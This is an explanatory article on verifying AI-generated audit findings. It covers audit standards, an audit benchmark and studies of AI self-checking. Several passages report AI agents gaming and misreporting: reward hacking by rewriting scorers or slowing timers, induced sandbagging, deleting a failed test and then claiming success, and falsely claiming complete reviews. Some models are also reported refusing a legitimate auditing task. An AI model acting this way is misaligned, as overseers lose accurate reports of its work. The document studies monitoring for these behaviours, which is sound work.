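# Can AI-generated audit recommendations be verified independently of the system that produced them?

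## What would make an audit recommendation independently verifiable?

An audit examines an organisation's records, processes or systems against a stated standard, for people who must rely on the result but cannot check for themselves. In a financial audit, an outside firm examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present its financial position fairly. Internal auditors work for the organisation itself and examine how it manages its risks. For example, they may check whether it ever pays the same invoice twice, or whether staff who leave lose their access to its systems. Auditors report the problems they find, and internal auditors often recommend fixes.

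AI systems now do part of this work. A large language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to interpret and generate text. A model family is the set of versions that come from one developer and one line of training. An AI agent is a system, usually built on one or more such models, that pursues a goal over many steps without a person's instruction at each one. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), distinguishes agents from models in roughly this way in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes audit departments that use agents to test controls continuously, over whole populations of transactions instead of samples. A control is any step that management takes to keep a risk down, such as requiring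 a second signature on large payments. Agents are now also subject to audit themselves, because companies let them hold credentials and act between human reviews.

A recommendation is independently verifiable if someone who does not trust the first auditor can tell from the source evidence whether it is right. The easiest way to check an AI-generated recommendation is to ask the same system again, or another copy of the same model. How useful that is depends on which claim is being checked, because a recommendation rests on several different kinds of claims.

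### The parts of a finding

The *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, defines a finding as the determination that a gap exists between the criteria (the rule or desired state) and the condition (what the auditor found). The auditor also identifies the root cause of the gap, where possible, and its effect, meaning the harm it has done or could do. The recommendation is the action the auditor proposes in response.

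Government auditors in the United States work with the same parts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, publishes the rulebook known as the Yellow Book, whose current edition is *Government Auditing Standards* (2024). GAO's *Requirements* for performance audits list criteria, condition, cause and effect, but auditors need to develop only the parts that the audit's objectives call for. If the objective is just to establish a programme's current state, the condition is enough.

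Auditors face a looser standard on cause than on the other parts. The IIA expects them to identify a root cause only "when possible", and to work it out with management. GAO says auditors may ask whether the evidence makes "a reasonable and convincing argument" that the stated cause is the key factor. It adds that poor performance often has several causes. Most remedies aim at the cause, so a remedy can be useless if the auditor has the cause wrong, even when every fact in the finding is true.

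In a hypothetical case, a company's AI auditor reviews a year's 10,000 supplier invoices. Its report lists 14 that duplicate bills the company had already paid, and in each case the second payment went to bank details that someone had recently changed. According to the report, the duplicates were paid because the payment software compares invoice numbers character by character, so 4471 and 4471-A pass as two different bills. The report recommends requiring a second employee to approve any payment to recently changed bank details.

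### Evidence and reperformance

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, sets out its rules for audit evidence in *AS 1105*. *AS 1105* defines evidence as all the information behind the auditor's conclusion, including information that contradicts management's claims. The evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. It is more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, if the auditor obtains it directly, or if it is an original document rather than a copy.

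The PCAOB holds that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. This matters more for language models than for people, because a model can write fifty pages in support of a finding at almost no cost, all from the same source. The PCAOB also holds that inquiry, which means questioning the company's staff, is never enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control works. Asking an AI auditor whether it stands by its finding is closest to inquiry, and there is no obvious reason to give its answer more weight.

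Stronger procedures return to the source evidence. In a recalculation, the auditor does the sums again. In a confirmation, an outside party such as a bank replies to the auditor in writing. In reperformance, as the PCAOB uses the term, the auditor independently carries out a procedure that company staff originally performed. A second checker can test the auditor's own work in the same way, by repeating the audit test from the source evidence without relying on the first auditor's account. The IIA requires audit records that would allow another informed and competent person to repeat the work and derive the same results.

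That rule is about as close as the profession comes to defining "independently verifiable", but someone who repeats a badly designed test will get the same bad answer. If the AI auditor looked for duplicates only among invoices with the same supplier number, anyone who faithfully repeats its procedure will get the same result and miss every duplicate that came in under a second supplier number.

A weaker test, also widely used, appears in the *Code of Ethics* (2026) of ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales. Accountants weighing an ethical question ask whether a reasonable and informed third party would probably reach the same conclusions from the facts that the accountant knows or ought to know. This is a sensible test of judgement but would be a poor test of an audit finding, because a reasonable third party given a list of 14 duplicates that contains an error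 would reach the wrong conclusion even with sound reasoning.

### Five claims and their checks

The invoice finding and its recommendation come apart into five claims.

| Claim | Part of the finding | Check that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The 14 duplicates exist | Condition | Compare the 14 pairs of invoices with bank records; ask the suppliers |
| There are no others | Extent of the condition | Search the full set of payments again |
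| Policy forbids them | Criteria | Read the policy in force on the payment dates |
| The matching rule is the cause | Cause | Rerun the payments through the old rule and a corrected one; look for rival causes |
| The new step would prevent them | Recommendation | Try it on past cases; follow up once it is in place |

Checking whether the 14 exist is the easy part. A person with access to the records can do it in an afternoon without AI, but still needs to consider where the records came from. If a supplier emailed an invoice to the company, and the company then gave it to the auditor, the PCAOB wants the auditor to test whether the company modified it, or to test the controls that would have prevented that. A statement sent directly by the bank avoids this problem. So does calling each supplier to ask which account is theirs, provided the phone number predates the change of bank details,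 since whoever altered the account may also have altered the number. The auditor can then add up the effect, or at least the money already lost.

That work doesn't cover the other 9,986 invoices. The AI auditor picked the 14 because they looked wrong, and under the PCAOB's rules an auditor can't project results from items selected for a particular characteristic to the rest of the population. All 14 could be real problems while another 40 go undetected. To support the claim "there are no others", a checker has to confirm that the 10,000 invoices are the complete set and then search the rest of them for problems.

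Sometimes anyone can check whether policy forbids the payments by comparing the rule that the AI auditor quotes with the text of the policy. But the IIA also accepts, as criteria, established practices and procedures that nobody has formally documented, and it requires auditors to judge whether the organisation's criteria are adequate. Even a written rule may need interpretation. If the policy tells staff to "verify" new bank details without explaining how, two careful readers may disagree about whether a clerk who replied to the supplier's email had verified them.

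To test the cause, a technician can run the 14 payments through the old matching rule to confirm that they pass, then through a corrected rule to confirm that it stops them. This is good evidence that the rule was one place where the company could have caught the fraud, but much weaker evidence that it was *the* cause. Someone altered those bank details, and the matching rule had no part in that. An outsider may have taken over a supplier's mailbox, or an employee with access to the supplier file may have made the changes. The IIA refers auditors to management because managers may understand the underlying causes better, but managers may also prefer to blame a faulty rule rather than a dishonest colleague.

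The claim about the new approval step is a prediction, so records of past payments can't settle it. A checker can confirm that the step would have applied to all 14 cases, since each payment went to recently changed details. The checker can't confirm that the second employee would have refused to sign, because someone who approves eighty payments a day may stop reading them. If the culprit is an insider, that person might even be the approver. The IIA has auditors discuss a recommendation's feasibility with management, weigh its costs against its benefits, later confirm that management has carried it out, and assess whether it solved the problem. The best evidence for a recommendation therefore comes from this follow-up, months after the auditor makes it.

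### Misses and false findings

An auditor can report a fault that does not exist (a false finding) or fail to report one that does (a miss). Suppose that one of the 14 "duplicates" was really for a second delivery of the same goods at the same price, and the company had actually paid 20 duplicates in the year. The AI auditor's report then has 13 true findings, one false finding and seven misses.

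A reviewer can discover the false finding by checking each item in the report, since looking up the invoice it lists in the delivery notes shows two deliveries. The seven misses can't be found this way because they aren't in the report. Auditors face the same problem with company accounts, where the PCAOB separates management's claim that recorded transactions occurred from its claim that the records are complete. An auditor tests the first claim by starting from the records and looking for the underlying events, and tests completeness by starting from events and looking for them in the records.

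Checking for misses also takes more work than checking for false findings, because the work grows with the population, here 10,000, rather than with the length of the report, here 14 items. A busy reviewer is likely to check only for false findings, so a report whose every item survived review can still give a badly wrong picture because of what it missed.

The FRC lists hallucinations (fabricated information) and omissions (missing information that should be there) among the defects of language model output. A false finding can come from a hallucinated invoice, but also from faulty reasoning about two real ones. One cause of omissions is that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so detail can be lost when the material exceeds that limit.

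Sometimes the material never reaches the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander report measurements by a provider of verification services that made 4,734 observations of 3,413 public web addresses. The provider had to exclude 82 addresses because its readings might have been partial. Of those, 74 had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its instrument would read. Each record was accurate and unaltered for the part the instrument had read. Similarly, if an export of the company's invoices stopped at row 8,000, the AI auditor's log would be accurate in every line but missing a fifth of the year's invoices. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it left out.

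### Three meanings of independence

Searching all 10,000 invoices again helps only if the second checker can find what the first one missed. Auditors have traditionally treated this problem as a self-review threat. GAO's *Independence* chapter defines this as the risk that auditors who have provided other services to an organisation will not properly evaluate their own earlier judgements or work when they audit it. GAO's examples include an auditor who reports on how well a system operates after designing it, and one who prepared the original data behind the records under audit. The IIA presumes that internal auditors lack objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. It also describes self-review bias, in which people overlook their mistakes because they lack a critical perspective on their own work.

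Both apply to the invoice case. If the AI auditor configures the new approval step and then tests it a year later, that is a classic self-review threat. If it only rereads its list of 14 and confirms that it is correct, the IIA's self-review bias fits better. This can happen without anyone planning it. The FRC observes that in many agentic systems a single model plays several roles during one task, and that critic is a common one, so a product's "reviewer" may be the same model that wrote the output, given a different prompt.

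GAO's remedies include having another audit organisation perform part of the work again, or having an auditor from outside the team review it. These safeguards are sensible for human auditors, but the threats that GAO lists concern money, careers, family ties, convictions and pressure from above. A second copy of the same model has no financial interest in the company and no relatives who work there, so it would pass most of those tests of independence, yet it would have all the same blind spots as the first copy.

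Ghanem and Al-Bander separate three meanings of independence and grade each one. They had in mind audits of AI agents, such as a procurement agent that matches invoices without anyone approving each step, and they apply the same questions when the auditor is itself an agent.

The finance director's department made the 14 payments, so if the director chooses the checker, writes its instructions and decides who sees the result, the check is weak however good the technology is. An outside firm with a right of access and a duty to report to the board would provide a stronger check.

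A checker under separate control can still share components with the system it checks. Ghanem and Al-Bander list the model, the data used to fine-tune and align it, its tools, its safety filters and the computers that host it. The outside firm might run its check on the same model family, or use the same software to turn scanned invoices into text. If that software drops the second page of every invoice, both systems will miss the same duplicates, even though the firm is independent of the finance director.

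Independent verification also depends on where the evidence comes from and whether anyone with a stake in the outcome could have altered it unnoticed. An outside firm using a model from a different developer still learns little if it works from a spreadsheet that the first AI auditor prepared, because any invoices left out of the spreadsheet will be missing from the firm's check too.

These three kinds of independence matter to different degrees for different claims. The source of the evidence is almost all that matters for confirming that the 14 duplicates exist, because with the bank's own records, even a checker from the same model family can compare account numbers, and a person can see whether it did so correctly. Shared components pose the greatest risk to the claim that there are no other duplicates, because two systems with the same blind spot will miss the same duplicates and both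 report that there are none. Control matters most for the cause and the remedy, where the evidence leaves room for judgement and the finance director has reason to prefer one answer.

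## How often are AI-generated audits wrong, and in what ways?

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on the kind of financial audit work that firms assign to junior staff and measured their errors. Licensed accountants determined the correct answers.

### A test on six invented companies

Real audit files are confidential, so the team wrote a program that generates fictional companies using about 250 linked quantities. For example, the program draws a company's revenue and its ratio of payroll to revenue from ranges set by its industry, then multiplies the two to get the payroll. The invoices, ledgers and bank records are mostly consistent because they all draw on the same quantities. To keep the numbers realistic, the team started from statistics on real past audits, with random noise added to limit what anyone could learn about a single audit.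 Auditors spent more than 1,100 hours developing and reviewing the material.

The six companies are in manufacturing and staffing services and have an average of 179 files each. In 45 of the 90 tasks, an agent receives a company's files and a blank workpaper, the spreadsheet in which an auditor records the tests performed, the evidence examined and the conclusions. In the other 45, the agent receives a completed workpaper and has to correct it. The workpaper lists the tests to do, so the agent doesn't have to plan the audit.

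Each workpaper has about ten scored checks, such as whether a particular transaction appears with the right amount, and it passes only if it meets all of them. A program grades the checks where it can locate the relevant cells, and a language model grades the harder cases. Every model attempted each of the 45 blank workpapers eight times.

| Model | Developer | Average attempt | All eight attempts | At least one of eight |
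|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 69% | 44% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 66% | 31% | 82% |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 47% | 18% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 44% | 18% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 44% | 13% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 40% | 7% | 64% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 39% | 13% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 33% | 2% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 29% | 16% | 58% |
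| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 29% | 0% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 28% | 18% | 44% |

The percentages are shares of workpapers that passed. They are lower than the scores on individual checks, where even the weakest model got 86% right and Opus 5.5 got 96%. Most of that gap arises because a workpaper passes only if every check is right. A model with a 96% chance of getting each check right would get all ten right in a ten-check workpaper only about two times in three.

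Opus 5.5 passed 20 of the 45 workpapers on all eight attempts, passed 19 on only some attempts, and never passed the other six. If every attempt at every workpaper had the same 69% chance of passing, only about 5% of workpapers would have passed all eight times, so the failures are concentrated in particular workpapers. Running the model again and comparing the answers could expose errors in the 19 that it passed only sometimes. This is less likely to help with the six it never passed, because the model may make the same mistake each time, though a workpaper can also fail a different check on each run.

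Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had nearly the same average but failed in different ways. Gemini passed eight workpapers every time and never passed 25 others. Kimi passed 26 workpapers at least once, but none of them every time.

The failures also cluster by subject. Averaged over all the models, 95% of attempts passed at checking that the list of journal entries was complete, compared with 17% at testing the riskier journal entries, 8% for revenue and 4% for accounts receivable (the money that customers owe). Auditors expected those last three areas to take the longest by hand, at six hours or more.

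These rates could be higher with more reasoning effort, since the team ran nearly all the models at a medium setting. At its maximum setting, GPT-6 Astra passed 71% of the time instead of 44%, at almost three times the cost. Someone who relies on an AI-generated workpaper may not know which setting produced it.

A workpaper that passes can still contain errors, because the checks cover only a sample of its contents. Real clients' files are also often messier than the ones used in the test. Huang and colleagues had too few workpapers completed by people to estimate a human pass rate, so the results don't show that the models are worse than junior auditors.

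### Errors of fact, evidence and judgement

Auditors compared the agents' work with reference workpapers and redid a limited number of the tests to see why workpapers failed. They identified four recurring types of error, which can overlap, but did not count how often each occurred.

One type of error is factual. An agent would add information to a workpaper without accounting for its effects, for example by putting figures in a table whose column total then wrongly included them. Someone can find this error by comparing the total with the ledger.

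Agents sometimes opened only the most obvious document and concluded that the details they needed weren't available. One agent read a summary schedule of shipments around the year end and reported that the details were missing, but they were in the full shipping log. The agent's report would look like caution to anyone who didn't have the files.

Agents also relied on the wrong source when "vouching" amounts, which means tracing them from the company's books to a document that supports them. Suppose the books show that a customer owed $40,000 at the end of December. If the customer paid $40,000 in January, the debt was probably real. Agents sometimes looked for such payments in a cash receipts report the client had prepared, when they should have used the bank statement. An employee who invented the sale could also type an invented payment into the client's report, but would find it much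 harder to put a deposit into the bank's records.

To find this error, a checker has to ask who prepared the cited report and then get the bank statement. Rereading the workpaper will not reveal it, because the workpaper shows $40,000 owed, $40,000 received and no difference, and these figures match the report. The debt may be real and the conclusion correct, but the workpaper gives no good reason to believe it.

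The fourth error is one of judgement. When agents lacked the information a test required, they often did other work instead of reporting that they couldn't do the test. For instance, auditors look at events after the year end because these can affect the year's accounts, as when a large customer goes bankrupt in January. Agents that had no records from after the year end filled in this part of the workpaper with transactions from the year itself, and every entry could be accurate. A reviewer who would have asked for the missing records if the section were blank may not notice that they are missing.

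A second AI pass fixed some of these problems. In the 45 correction tasks, ten of the models reviewed the same set of completed workpapers, 13 of which passed before the review. Opus 5.5 raised that number to 28, while GPT-6 Astra raised it to only 15. Every model raised the average, but some individual workpapers got worse.

Several of the stronger models did worse when correcting a draft than when starting from a blank workpaper. With Opus 5.5, 62% of workpapers passed in the correction tasks and 69% passed when it started from blank. With GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 33% and 44%. Some weaker models, such as GLM-5.2, did better with a draft. Each model reviewed each workpaper only once, so some of these differences may be chance. Still, they are a reason to have a capable checker redo the work instead of editing the draft.

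The agents' explanations also make their work harder to review. The auditors found that agents wrote at length about how they reached an answer, often in sentence fragments, but were less clear about what the evidence showed. The agents typically finished in seven to twelve minutes, compared with an estimated two to twelve hours for a person, but that estimate leaves out senior review and any corrections.

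### A report with invented sources

A report by Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting firms, contained much cruder errors. It cited academic papers that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Deloitte had reviewed the computer systems that Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations uses to apply automatic penalties in the welfare system. The department agreed to pay about A$440,000 (US$290,000) for the review and published the 237-page report in July 2025.

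Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors. He first noticed a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. Rudge had never heard of the book, and its title was outside Crawford's field. After a journalist passed on an academic's concerns, Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, asked Deloitte for an answer by the end of the day.

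Deloitte disclosed in the revised report that the writers had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI service. It did not respond when the Associated Press asked whether AI had produced the errors. The firm refunded more than A$97,000, according to CFO Dive. In a letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) accepted that it had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". The failure it admitted was in its own review of the report, although a later opinion piece by Germer (2026) is titled *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*.

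The nonexistent papers are errors of fact, and checking a library catalogue is enough to expose them. The invented quotation is a more serious error of fact because it concerns the audit criteria. Rudge pointed out that the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was complying with the law, so misquoting a judge meant misstating the standard for compliance.

A false citation can also misrepresent the auditor's work. The first version of the companion *Statement of Assurance* listed a review of academic literature among Deloitte's methods, with a footnote that began with a title attributed to Crawford. Such a footnote is part of the evidence that somebody did the reading, so if the source doesn't exist, the reader has reason to doubt the literature review as well as the reference.

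Deloitte wrote in the revised report that the changes "in no way impact or affect" its findings and recommendations (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations also said that the recommendations hadn't changed. That may be reasonable, since the review mainly compared a computer system with policies and business rules, and a recommendation to fix the system might not depend on any of the academic papers. But keeping the recommendations doesn't show that anyone retested them, and Deloitte was vouching for its own work. The first round of corrections also seems to have missed some errors, because the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* page records a further corrected version in February 2026.

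### Audits of AI agents

The main evidence in an audit of an AI agent is often its transcript, a record of what the agent wrote and did at each step. To test how well AI can audit transcripts, researchers need some in which people have already identified the misconduct. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assembled such a collection, *MALT* (2025), which contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them by hand.

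METR focused on two kinds of misconduct. In reward hacking, an agent gets around the rules of a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. In sandbagging, it deliberately performs below its ability. METR's collection has 103 transcripts in which agents engaged in reward hacking without being told to. Sandbagging was harder to find, so METR produced most of its sandbagging examples by telling a model to sabotage tasks, then removing mentions of that instruction from the model's written reasoning.

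METR then had various language models read the transcripts and give each a suspicion score from 0 to 10. It estimated that its researchers could handle a false-flag rate of about 5%, or one in twenty innocent transcripts flagged for review. At that rate, the best models caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, using two of the original models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-flag rate, the strongest model caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, so sandbagging was about as hard to catch as before.

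Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to do the task. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have worked, but kept METR's to make the results comparable. Refusals can also change which model does an audit. In another test of AI investigators, *How good are slop vestigators*, five of six Opus 5 runs switched to the older Opus 4.8 partway through. An audit record therefore needs to show both the model the auditor chose and the model that did the work.

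All the models in Hall and Thompson's test caught one flagrant case, in which OpenAI's o3 rewrote the scoring function so that every answer would pass. They missed some trickier ones. But METR found that a model can miss obvious misconduct too. In one transcript, an agent asked to speed up a program instead slowed down the clock that the scorer used, so the program appeared to run a thousand times faster. The code was in the transcript, with a comment describing the trick. The model reviewing it, o4-mini, gave a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. This was an error of fact, and the explanation made it worse by giving a specific false assurance.

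Catch rates like these probably overstate how well the checkers perform, because they count only faults that somebody already knew about. METR found its examples of reward hacking through odd scores, keyword searches and some help from AI, so the total leaves out any misconduct that all three missed. METR also warns that its artificial sandbagging examples are often obvious. An agent that sandbagged well might look like a weaker model, and a single transcript might then contain no evidence of it. Even on these artificial examples, the checkers did noticeably worse when METR hid the agents' written reasoning.

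Recognising known kinds of misconduct is also easier than working out what happened in an open-ended investigation. *How good are slop vestigators* scored each model's report 70% on how many of the findings it covered and 30% on the quality of its summary. The best model averaged 51.5%.

### False alarms when faults are rare

When most transcripts are fine, even a 5% false-flag rate can give reviewers many more false flags than real ones. Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain misconduct. A checker with METR's 87% catch rate would flag 87 of those and miss 13. It would also flag 495 of the 9,900 innocent transcripts, so only 15% of the 582 flags would be real.

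In general, if *p* is the share of items with a real fault, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-flag rate, the share of flags that are real is

*cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Raising the catch rate would barely increase the share of flags that are correct. Even if the checker caught all 100 bad transcripts, that share would be only 17%. Cutting the false-flag rate to 1% would raise it to 47%, but the same checker would have to do this by flagging only the most suspicious transcripts, so it would miss more real faults.

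The problem is easy to overlook in testing because test collections contain a high proportion of faults. METR's collection has 103 cases of reward hacking and 1,014 transcripts that people had confirmed were free of it. At the same rates, the checker would produce about 90 correct flags and 51 false ones on this collection, which makes the problem look manageable.

A plausible rate of bad transcripts in real work is one in 100. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found severe overstatement of success in about 2% of them and severe evasion of monitoring in about another 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the whole set. If 2% of transcripts are bad, about a quarter of those flagged are actually bad.

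The checker is still useful. If a person takes 20 minutes to read each transcript, reviewing the 582 flagged ones will take 194 hours, compared with more than 3,300 hours for all 10,000. About 1 in 700 of the unflagged transcripts contains misconduct, compared with 1 in 100 overall. That may be low enough for routine monitoring, but not where one missed case could do serious harm.

Hall and Thompson similarly think the models they tested are unsuitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. In the example, the checker flags 5.82% of transcripts. Subtracting the 5% false-flag rate leaves 0.82%, and dividing that by the difference between the catch rate and the false-flag rate (0.82) gives the true figure of 1%.

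When misconduct is this rare, though, the estimate is very sensitive to errors in the false-flag rate. If that rate is 5.5% on this company's transcripts, the checker will flag about 6.3% of them, and the same calculation will put misconduct at 1.6%, more than one and a half times the true rate. To avoid that error, someone has to read a sample of the flagged transcripts and count how many contain actual misconduct.

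## Why is a system's check of its own work weak evidence?

A self-check is a review of an output by the same system that produced it. When an AI auditor adds to its report that it has verified the findings, it is usually describing a self-check. AI agents that fail at long tasks often had the evidence they needed to notice the mistake and didn't use it, so rereading their own work may help them less than it helps people, who catch many of their slips that way.

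Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. For each run, they recorded the earliest error that led to the failure and anything in the transcript that contradicted it. The error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 68 runs (72%), contrary evidence appeared before the failure. In 41 of those, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

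A language model annotated the runs, and no people independently annotated them to test its accuracy. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how often an agent's checks succeed. Controlled experiments, including two that Wang and colleagues cite, give a better idea of why the checks fail.

### The same mistaken premise

If a checker starts from the assumption that caused an error, the error looks correct. In ten of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a manager agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different one, so any check within the team could only confirm an answer to the wrong question. Even when something flagged a problem, the agents typically changed their next action but kept the false assumption. Similarly, an AI auditor that looks for duplicate invoices only under the same supplier number can reread its work and find nothing wrong.

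Early research on self-correction mostly did not address this problem. In *Self-Refine* and *Reflexion*, both from 2023, a model criticised its own answer, or wrote itself lessons after a failed attempt, and then tried again. Results improved, but *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) points out that both methods assume the error has already been found.

Recent AI agents often fail to acknowledge their own mistakes. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people marked the first mistake in agents' runs on software, computer-use and scientific tasks. Language models then read what the agents wrote afterwards to check whether they acknowledged it. In 38.5% of the runs with a mistake, the agent never did. Agents that noticed a mistake usually did so because an error message had appeared. When nothing was visibly broken,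 they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

A system may still accept its own mistakes when it checks its work in a new session. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six small models on questions about medical images, such as which side of the body shows an abnormality. Each model answered a question and then, in a new session, judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. They were also more likely to accept a wrong answer of their own than one from another model, even though they weren't told which model had written it.

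Approval from such a lenient checker is weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are right, and the checker accepts all 50 along with 71% of the wrong ones. An accepted answer then has a 58% chance of being right, up from 50% before the check.

Jin and colleagues then hid the first answer and had the model solve the problem again. In 79% of the cases where the first answer was wrong, the second was the same or compatible with it. The model misread the image in the same way even without its first answer to influence it. Repeating the check didn't help much either. When the team fed the verdicts back to the models over five rounds, the models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of their initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset. A leading model might do much better on invoices than these small models did on scans, but a model's tendency to repeat its own misreading doesn't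 depend on images.

### The same incomplete evidence

A system usually checks its own work against the material it already has. If that material is wrong or incomplete, rereading it won't help unless the fault is visible.

Kraishan tested this by tampering with the tools that agents used in 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or placing trades. In some runs the tool returned an explicit error message. In others it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with one entry missing. The agents reported a problem in 91.3% of runs with error messages, but in only 58.8% of runs with wrong values. The 58.8% may overstate how often they detected the wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the tool had worked properly.

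Telling an agent to check its results made little difference in one experiment. Kraishan instructed two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was as expected. They detected 59.6% of the wrong values with the instruction and 60.6% without it. All six models in the experiment are now fairly old, and the instruction might work better on others. Models that reason at length before answering detected fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts, so more reasoning wasn't an easy fix either.

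An invoice export that stops early can go unnoticed because the AI auditor receives no error message.

Agents also leave available evidence unread. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, five file-review tasks. These included a security audit of a billing service and a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release. Each model could take in all of a task's files at once. The team counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else, yet agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

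The team had planted defects in the files. Agents reported 83% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 2% when they hadn't. An agent that rereads its report has almost no chance of finding a defect in a file it never opened. The 68% figure isn't a general rate for AI reviews, though, because the team designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, and simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the same behaviour.

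### A preference for its own work

A model can have all the evidence it needs and still rate its own work too highly, a bias researchers call self-preference. Two 2024 papers, summarised in *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), shaped the early discussion. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and linked this ability to its preference for that text. Wataoka and colleagues offered the simpler explanation that models give higher scores to text they can easily predict, which includes their own.

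A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, not because it is biased. To separate these explanations, Khullar and colleagues had models write patches for real software problems and rate them for correctness, then used tests to establish which patches worked. When the models saw their patches in a new conversation, as if someone else had supplied them, they rated a working patch above a broken one about 99% of the time. When they rated each patch in the same response in which they wrote it, that figure fell to 89%. Ratings rose most for broken patches, where errors matter most if the rating is meant to stop bad work.

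The bias in a model's review of its own code depended mainly on whether the code appeared in the conversation as the model's own output. Telling the model that it had written the code had little effect, and longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a similar gap in correction. Models often fixed an error that appeared to come from someone else but left the same error in their own output. Tsui called this the self-correction blind spot and measured it at 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that the blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models and that adding the word "Wait" after the error cut it by 89.3%. The models evidently had much of the knowledge they needed to correct themselves but did not use it in ordinary generation.

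Self-preference has not clearly declined in newer models. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce the bias and could make it worse.

However, the size and even the direction of the bias vary. In *UDA* (2025), models rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did. A reader therefore can't correct for self-preference by subtracting a fixed amount from every AI auditor's confidence.

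### Checks that never happened

Sometimes a system claims to have done a check that it did not do. In the file-review experiment, Smyth and colleagues compared each agent's final report with the record of which files it had opened. In 409 (53%) of the 774 runs that left files unopened, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything. In another 213 (28%), it did not disclose the gap, and in only 152 (20%) did it do so. The instructions had asked the agents to explain how they scoped their review, and nothing in the tasks encouraged them to hide anything.

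The false claims often hid real defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to a partial review missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew that someone still had to check the other files.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, because a grader who sees only the final report can't tell whether the work it describes was done. They didn't test this explanation, but OpenAI blamed this kind of grading for false claims by its earlier model o3. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding reports of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 94% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

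False reports are also common in ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents wrote for real users and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. This is far higher than the roughly 2% Zhang found for severe overstatement of success, mainly because Yang and colleagues counted any unfaithful claim, however minor.

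They also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, and 69% of them overstated success. In one case, a user asked an agent to repair a database that was missing some tables. The agent changed the code and reported that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The agent re-examined its code only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors. It then found that the code was discarding every command meant to create a table.

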